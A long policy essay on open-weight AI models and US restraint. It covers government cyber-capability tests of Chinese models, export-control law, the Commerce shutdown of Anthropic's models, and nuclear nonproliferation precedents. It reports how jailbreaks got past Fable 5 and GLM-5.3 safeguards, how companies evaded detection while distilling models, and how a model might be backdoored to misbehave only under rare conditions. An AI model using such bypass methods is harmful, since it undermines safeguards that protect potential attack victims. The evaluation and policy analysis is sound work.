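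The best evidence of CAISI's independence is that it has published results its political superiors would not have wanted. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in ability and price for a fair comparison. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai. Without that prompt, the model would have scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

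### Danger to everyone else

Of CAISI's tests, the hacking tests are the most relevant to a bargain to withhold frontier model weights. For these, CAISI switched off the separate filters that normally surround American closed models, so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

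Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in the same assessment, up from 21.4 percent in CAISI's earlier report, so differences of a few points between reports may not mean much.

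Kimi K3 came closer to the leaders in attacking a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. A real network would be harder, because this one had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

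Two governments examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot before anyone could download it, which is encouraging for a shared test. But Moonshot had not agreed with them on what would happen if the results were bad, and it published the weights anyway.

On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model yet at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a study in which Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blog Donweb reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

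Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which American agencies accuse of copying Anthropic's models, so Anthropic has more than one reason to publish an alarming study. But testers outside Anthropic also found a large advance. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

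Z.ai doesn't deny that the model is capable. Axios reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company argues that this capability is useful for defence. Baptista and Chen reported that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have tools that a few closed developers would otherwise control. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit.

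Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less useful than its comparison of ability. The simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude. But Claude is a closed model with filters that customers can't remove, so the comparison supports keeping dangerous models closed but doesn't show that an American open model would be safer than GLM-5.3.

Lambert replied on October 6 that GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used.

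A joint report of November 20, 2026, by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those public reports are right, open models are already helping people commit serious crimes, but the reports don't establish how much the model helped or whether the attacker could have used something else.

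### What these tests leave out

CAISI has not described in detail any worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and it warned that its results show only how easily people can misuse it through prompts.

Whether the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on the wording. It refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, although these also asked it to build attacks. A hacker who leaves out the malicious purpose may therefore not need to alter the model.

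CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that gives wrong instructions for growing a virus would look dangerous on this test but be of little use to a terrorist. This is a serious gap because the case for withholding weights is strongest in biology.

In the safeguard tests, the American models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had their filters switched on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any extra protection that Z.ai adds to its hosted service. The tests fairly compared what users get from an American service with what they get from a Chinese download, but they were a poor measure of how carefully American and Chinese developers train their models. CAISI warned that tests of the hosted versions might give different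 results.

### Whether American open models face the same tests

CAISI included gpt-oss in its DeepSeek study, but only for comparison. By December 2026, the list of the centre's news kept by NIST, the standards agency that houses it, included reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none devoted to an American open model. The list does include a joint British and American test of a closed model before its release, from when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST has since renamed CAISI as CAISSI.

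The difference has an innocent explanation. The Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models. The most capable open models are also Chinese, so an agency with limited staff would reasonably evaluate GLM-5.3 before a weaker American model. CAISI also works privately with American developers, so it may know more about their models than it publishes.

A foreign government can't see private tests, but it can see that the US government publishes the faults of Chinese open models and that the August framework exempted American open models from review. The US government could address much of the complaint by running the same published tests on Nvidia's Nemotron or Amazon's Ergo. This would take little extra work because CAISI already has the benchmarks and servers. Anyone with enough hardware could check the public part of the results.

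Such a report would also separate the effect of openness from that of the developer's nationality. If jailbreaks worked on Nemotron as often as on GLM-5.2, the weakness would probably have more to do with running a model without outside filters than with where its developer is based. If they worked much less often on Nemotron, the US government would have evidence that American developers train their open models more carefully.

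### What the September advisory is about

In a September 8 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe how Chinese AI companies allegedly trained their models on the answers of American ones. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory does not focus mainly on whether the Chinese models are dangerous to use.

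US agencies describe an underground market of resellers, called transfer stations, that gives Chinese companies access to American models despite the developers' efforts to block them. The companies also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and spread requests across many services to avoid detection. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

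Most of the recommendations are for American AI companies. The companies should look for accounts that use their full allowance immediately, compare behaviour across accounts, and share information about suspicious customers. They could also quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. SecureWorld points out that a company might mistakenly give worse answers to an honest customer who asks a lot of questions, and that nobody has said who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

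SecureWorld also questions some of the evidence. The agencies infer that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but offer no direct proof that Beijing knew about it or ordered it. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, but they give no independent estimate.

SecureWorld's account of the advisory lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and several Claude models among those that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek published the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, before those American models came out, so it could have used them only for later versions, such as V3.1.

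Even if every accusation is true, copying a model's answers is a different offence from publishing a dangerous model. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the trade restrictions Washington was expected to impose on Chinese companies were meant "to protect investment in American frontier AI models". Washington can pursue this legitimate aim while also worrying about safety, but Brazil has no obvious reason to give up downloadable models to improve American investors' returns.

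The advisory raises a practical difficulty for a restraint bargain. If Chinese companies can improve their open models by querying hosted American ones, every partner with hosted access is another possible route for copying. An offer of access would therefore need controls on how partners use it, or it could shorten the lead that makes the offer valuable.

### The House committees want an American alternative

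The House committees began their investigation in April 2026 because they feared a repeat of the problems with Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone networks kept buying the two companies' cheap equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

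The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. No American open model competes on both price and performance. The committees also describe open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say that developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away. Some new licences, for example, require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

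Most of this concerns commerce and dependence. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss. This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only under rare conditions. But a warning about faults that tests can't detect is hard to disprove, and it applies to any weights whose training outsiders can't inspect, so India could raise the same concern about an American open model.

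The committees rely mainly on CAISI and Anthropic when discussing danger to other people. They add that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in hacking, although Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The others cover identifying which models American organisations run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and working with allies on lasting rules. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) adds that the committees want to bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

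Replacing Chinese models with American ones would help with several of these worries. American companies would depend less on Beijing and could more easily hold the developer responsible for a security flaw. But if an American company published a model as capable as GLM-5.3, hackers could download it and remove its safeguards in the same way.

It wouldn't necessarily make things much worse either, because GLM-5.3 is already public and the US government could still promise to withhold anything more dangerous. But companies choose Chinese models partly because those models are close to the frontier. Developers of an American alternative will be under constant pressure to release slightly more capable models to compete with each new Chinese release.

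## Whether Washington can bind American developers and its own successors

An American developer trying to keep up with Chinese releases may want to publish weights that Washington has promised to withhold. To keep the promise, officials would need the legal power to stop the developer. They would probably use export controls, which can stop a company from sending weights to a customer in Brazil but generally don't apply if the company publishes the same weights online. Officials could try to extend the controls to published weights, but a court might strike down the new rule, and the next president could drop it.

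### Why published weights fall outside export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. These include goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the purpose. Even within the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

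BIS usually works from a public list of controlled items, but it can also tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used these "is informed" letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

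Export controls mostly exempt published material. The regulation's online text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified software and technology that has been made available to the public without restrictions on redistribution. Keeping a file from one foreign buyer achieves little if anyone can download it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Open-weight models will usually qualify, although a model whose licence limits redistribution might not.

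BIS can narrow this exemption. It already makes exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Adding dangerous weights to the exceptions might be the quickest way to stop a company from publishing them. BIS wouldn't have to consult the public first, because Congress has freed export-control rules from that requirement. But a later administration could remove the exception just as quickly. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. To support a promise to withhold weights, the controls have to apply before release.

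### The diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the diffusion rule, which limited exports of AI chips and added a control on model weights that applied only to certain advanced closed models. A company would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, about 20 times as many as OpenAI later used for gpt-oss-120b.

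Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions. For most other places, including Brazil, BIS would normally refuse a licence. BIS deliberately left apps and hosted services unrestricted, so Brazilians could still use the models through them, much as they would under a restraint bargain.

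BIS exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it promised to keep monitoring the risks, as NTIA had recommended. The exemption also covered people who adapted an open model with up to 2 × 10^25 further operations, and sometimes more.

The control on closed models depended on how good the best open model was. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. It therefore set the threshold for control at 10^26 training operations or the number a developer would need to match the best open model, whichever was larger.

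If a Chinese company published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, American companies could export the weights of any closed model trained with less than that, without any decision by BIS. This marginal-risk reasoning let the publisher of the best open model, in any country, loosen American controls. If BIS refused a company a licence to send weights to one Brazilian firm, the company could also publish them, and the firm could download them legally.

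The rule also offered governments a trade similar to a restraint bargain, with chips as the reward. It capped the advanced chips that most countries could import, but BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

Countries had little time to take it up. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "stifled American innovation". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had not yet published the formal repeal, so the text remained in the regulations. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the administration's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule.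 A government that had given assurances in return for chips could therefore have lost what it was promised through a press release, without a formal repeal.

### How Commerce cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce restricted hosted access worldwide seventeen months after BIS had chosen to leave it unrestricted. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The think tank CEPA reports that Britain had reviewed it too.

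Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. When the company repeated the tests, much weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but anyone with the hardware can check it on Kimi.

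According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

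On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for tests.

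### The legal dispute that no court settled

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require licences when an export might help military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. He applied it to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The other, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used this power before.

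The bigger question was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was then considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

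Fable 5 users never see the weights, but Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this reply weak because export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to Commerce and thought its authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

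A letter from Commerce telling a company not to send unpublished weights abroad would be easier to defend than the one Lutnick sent, because handing over weights probably does count as releasing technology. It is less clear whether such a letter could stop the company from publishing the weights, since posting them would also make them "published" and so exempt.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers at Spencer Fane. No judge had ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used.

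Two Democratic and two Republican House members also challenged the order. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what standard Commerce had applied and whether it had skipped legally required consultation and public notice. They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, which is a hard question for Commerce to answer if Anthropic's tests of Kimi were right.

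### What foreign users learned from it

The episode shows that Washington can cut off a hosted American model within hours. That power would help it enforce a restraint bargain, but users in Brazil and India lost access even though nobody had accused either country of breaking a rule.

Lutnick also needed very few people to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary testing process. This is some evidence that Washington can make developers cooperate, but it is less reassuring for foreign governments, because the State Department, which would presumably negotiate a promise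 of access, would have no formal chance to object if Commerce cut that access off.

Access also returned unevenly. On June 26 the government approved American organisations for Mythos 5, but four days later Anthropic was still seeking approval for some of its international partners. In July, people familiar with the policy told CNBC that the administration would decide which partners got new frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official said companies made those decisions.

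*The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), an opinion piece for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, presents the shutdown as proof that countries need their own AI. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) argues that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies, since Washington may have had a real security concern. Christakis may well be right about the motive, but a hospital that depends on the model loses it either way, and good relations with Washington might do less to prevent an accidental cut-off than a deliberate one.

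### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If Washington banned the publication of dangerous weights, a developer could argue that the ban violated the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post encryption software online.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued over a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The judges treated his source code as speech and the licence as a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not promptly get a judge to review a refusal. The decision is not binding precedent,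 because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court left the licensing rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court, noting that national security might outweigh the interest in speech and that judges should take into account what the code can do.

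Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code because people can't read them, which makes them more like a compiled program. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and other researchers study them. Even if courts treated weights as speech, they might accept a narrow rule based on tests of what a model can do, though they would probably be more suspicious of a general ban on publishing frontier weights.

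In the Lawfare article *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide within a short fixed time and, if they wanted to block a film, to go to court and prove their case. A similar system for weights might give the government 30 days to test a model, after which it would have to let the company publish the weights or ask a judge to block their release.

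Such a system would give foreign governments a known standard and a judge's decision, which would be better than a secret letter. Washington could promise to go to court over a dangerous model, but it could not guarantee that it would win.

Court delays are a particular problem when nobody can reverse a publication. If a judge suspended the ban while the case continued, the developer could post the weights immediately, and a government victory a year later would accomplish very little. Something similar happened with files for 3D-printed guns. In 2018 the State Department settled a lawsuit by agreeing to let the company Defense Distributed publish them. The company posted the files on July 27, and people had downloaded copies before a federal judge blocked publication four days later.

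### Who can undo each kind of promise

A promise to withhold weights could take several legal forms, and some are much easier to undo than others.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The same day |
| Executive order | Any later president | The same day |
| Commerce regulation | The department | Commerce can stop enforcing it the same day |
| Executive agreement | Any later president | The same day, unless it requires notice |
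| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years, though a president may stop enforcing it sooner |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | After the notice period, often six months or a year |

A company pledge avoids the legal problems above because it is voluntary, but it is also the easiest commitment to abandon, and a company is most likely to abandon it when a competitor publishes a better model. Executive policy lasts only as long as presidents agree with it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Ronald Reagan ended Jimmy Carter's halt to commercial nuclear fuel reprocessing within a year of taking office.

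The Iran nuclear deal shows how this can affect a foreign partner. In July 2015, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits.

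Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad by then, but it could enrich more, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits. A broken promise to withhold weights would be harder to repair, because a later president could rejoin the agreement but could not recall weights that companies had already published.

A statute is harder to undo because both houses of Congress have to vote to repeal it, and then either the president has to sign the repeal or Congress has to override a veto. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. A president could do the same with a ban on publishing weights. Congress could reduce this danger by letting state governments enforce the ban too.

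A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so it usually has backing from both parties. Even so, presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving the required six months' notice. Congress tried to prevent a similar withdrawal from NATO with a 2023 law that requires the president to get either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A treaty on weights could have the same protection, and Congress would probably also need to pass a statute to bind companies. That combination would be the most durable, but it would need far more political support than any federal limit on open weights has had.

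How long the promise must last depends partly on China. If Chinese developers keep publishing at their current pace, people will probably be able to download an equivalent of any withheld American model within a year, so a promise about that model would need to last for only part of one president's term. Brazil would want the same promise about later models, but if a new president refused, Brazil could stop keeping its side of the bargain.

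If China withheld its weights too, American restraint would have to last longer. If each new president had an 80 percent chance of keeping the rule, it would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving three of them. By then, American companies might have more than a decade of unpublished models to release if the rule lapsed.

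## What double standards did to nuclear nonproliferation

The closest precedent for a restraint bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while nearly all the others promised never to build any and expected help with nuclear power in return. Governments without the bomb have complained of a double standard ever since. The United States gave them further grounds by deciding case by case which other countries could have the technology for making bomb material. Yet the treaty has lasted more than half a century, so its history gives some idea of how much damage such complaints do.

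### What each side promised

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the full text, but four articles contain the exchange:

- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a country without them to make them.
- Under Article II, the other members will not acquire or make nuclear weapons.
- Under Article IV, every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology will help others use it.
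- Under Article VI, all members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

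The promises are unequal in practice as well as on paper. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them, but nobody inspects progress on disarmament under Article VI, which has no deadline and requires only negotiation. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but neither has shown much sign of giving up the rest. Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that for much of the developing world, the treaty's problems are overwhelmingly about fairness.

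The list of obligations has also grown. In 1997, after inspectors had missed secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more sites at shorter notice. Joining is voluntary, but Washington has pressed every country to do so.

A second dispute comes from Article IV. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same machines can reach the roughly 5 percent that most power reactors need or the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The treaty doesn't forbid members to enrich uranium under inspection, but the United States has tried to stop the technology from spreading, partly through "123 agreements". A country needs one of these agreements, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel.

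### Carter tries to lead by example

Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which reprocessing separates out so that it can be used in new fuel or a bomb. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and American politicians began to ask whether their own industry should reprocess at all. According to a history published by PBS, President Ford put a new reprocessing plant on hold five days before the 1976 election.

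Jimmy Carter won that election, and on April 7, 1977, he announced that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow. But he also cited economic evidence and said that a nuclear power programme could do without reprocessing. Some electoral calculation was involved too. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) describes how opposing reprocessing had let him please environmentalists during the campaign without turning against nuclear power.

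None of the main reprocessing countries followed. Carter told reporters that he wasn't trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and West Germany, which had less oil of their own. Japan started its plant at Tokai that autumn after negotiating with Washington, which controlled the fuel. Britain approved a large new plant in 1978, and France expanded its own. Carter also persuaded dozens of countries to study the question together, but the study ended in 1980 without endorsing a halt.

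Exports of reprocessing plants did slow. France said in December 1976 that it would stop selling them to new customers, West Germany did the same in June 1977, and France later pulled out of a contract with Pakistan. But the French decision came before Carter took office, and Washington had been pressing both governments directly. Carter's example can at most have made that pressure look less hypocritical.

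Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981 and left the decision to private companies, none of which went ahead. *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (Clements, 2024) attributes this to financial and technical obstacles that remain today. Clements directs a group that campaigns against reprocessing, but the companies' choices support his explanation. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, argued that two decades of experience had shown Carter to be right. The policy lasted about four years, but companies held back for decades because reprocessing didn't pay. That may also be why the American example persuaded so few people, since the United States had plenty of uranium and coal and could easily do without reprocessing.

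### An exception for India

By 2005 India had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 and was still outside the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that sell most of the world's nuclear technology, generally refused to supply states that didn't accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India wanted fuel and reactors, and President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner, offered to seek an exemption.

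In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and could go on making plutonium in the other eight reactors. Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none, and that India had not sold bomb technology to anyone. Opponents thought India was getting the main benefit of the treaty without accepting the main obligation.

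The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands shared their doubts, and China raised objections near the end. The critics wanted trade to stop automatically if India conducted another nuclear test, and the exemption to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. After heavy American lobbying and a new Indian statement on testing, the group approved the exemption on September 6, 2008, without an automatic cut-off.

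India got its fuel from Russia, Kazakhstan and others. American industry got much less than Bush had promised. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes weaker nuclear rules, noted that no American company had sold India a reactor since the deal. India also signed an Additional Protocol, though critics consider it weak.

Other governments used the exception for India to justify their own. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, saying an older contract covered them. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, arguing in part that the India deal had let its rival get ahead. Both probably had enough reason to act this way already, since China had been supplying Pakistan for years and Pakistan wanted more plutonium, but the exception made it harder for Washington to object.

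No country left the NPT over India, and the suppliers also repaired some of the damage. In 2011 they agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to members of the treaty, which gave the 2008 critics part of what they had wanted.

### The Emirates and the neighbour's better terms

In April 2009 President Obama said that no approach to nuclear cooperation would work if it were "based on the denial of rights to nations that play by the rules" (quoted in a U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council brochure, 2012). Six weeks later his administration signed an agreement in which the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The Bush administration had signed an earlier version that January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, so the deal survived a change of president before it took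 effect.

American officials called it the "gold standard" and hoped that the rest of the region would accept the same terms. In case others refused, the UAE secured a clause requiring that its terms be no worse than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets better terms, the UAE doesn't receive them automatically, but it can ask for details and for talks on changing its own agreement.

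Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* recounts that Egypt and Türkiye considered working with the United States but would not accept a permanent ban on enrichment, and both turned to Russia for reactors. Jordan also resisted such a ban. The UAE kept its promise not to enrich and built four reactors with a South Korean company.

The first test came in 2015, when the nuclear deal with Iran let a US adversary keep a limited enrichment programme, although the UAE, a US partner, had given up enrichment. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, writes that the UAE raised the issue with Washington afterwards. It is doubtful whether the clause applied, because the Iran deal was not a 123 agreement, and the UAE went on without enrichment.

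The Saudi deal is a much clearer test. Talks between Washington and Riyadh lasted more than a decade, mostly because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. As a senator, Marco Rubio had sponsored a bill to require both. In July 2026, when Rubio was secretary of state, the Trump administration signed an agreement without either requirement.

According to the Arms Control Association's analysis of the text sent to Congress on August 24, the American and Saudi governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, the kingdom could enrich uranium to 5 percent and, after another study, to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. One reported plan is a "black box", a plant on Saudi soil that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges.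 The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Inspectors would get extra access, but only to sites involved in the cooperation, and two side letters remain secret.

The choice of Saudi Arabia as a partner makes this harder to defend. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". The administration replies that the terms are strong and the partnership is valuable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the partnership as lasting decades and worth billions of dollars. Ganapathy adds that Washington may have feared losing the Saudis to China.

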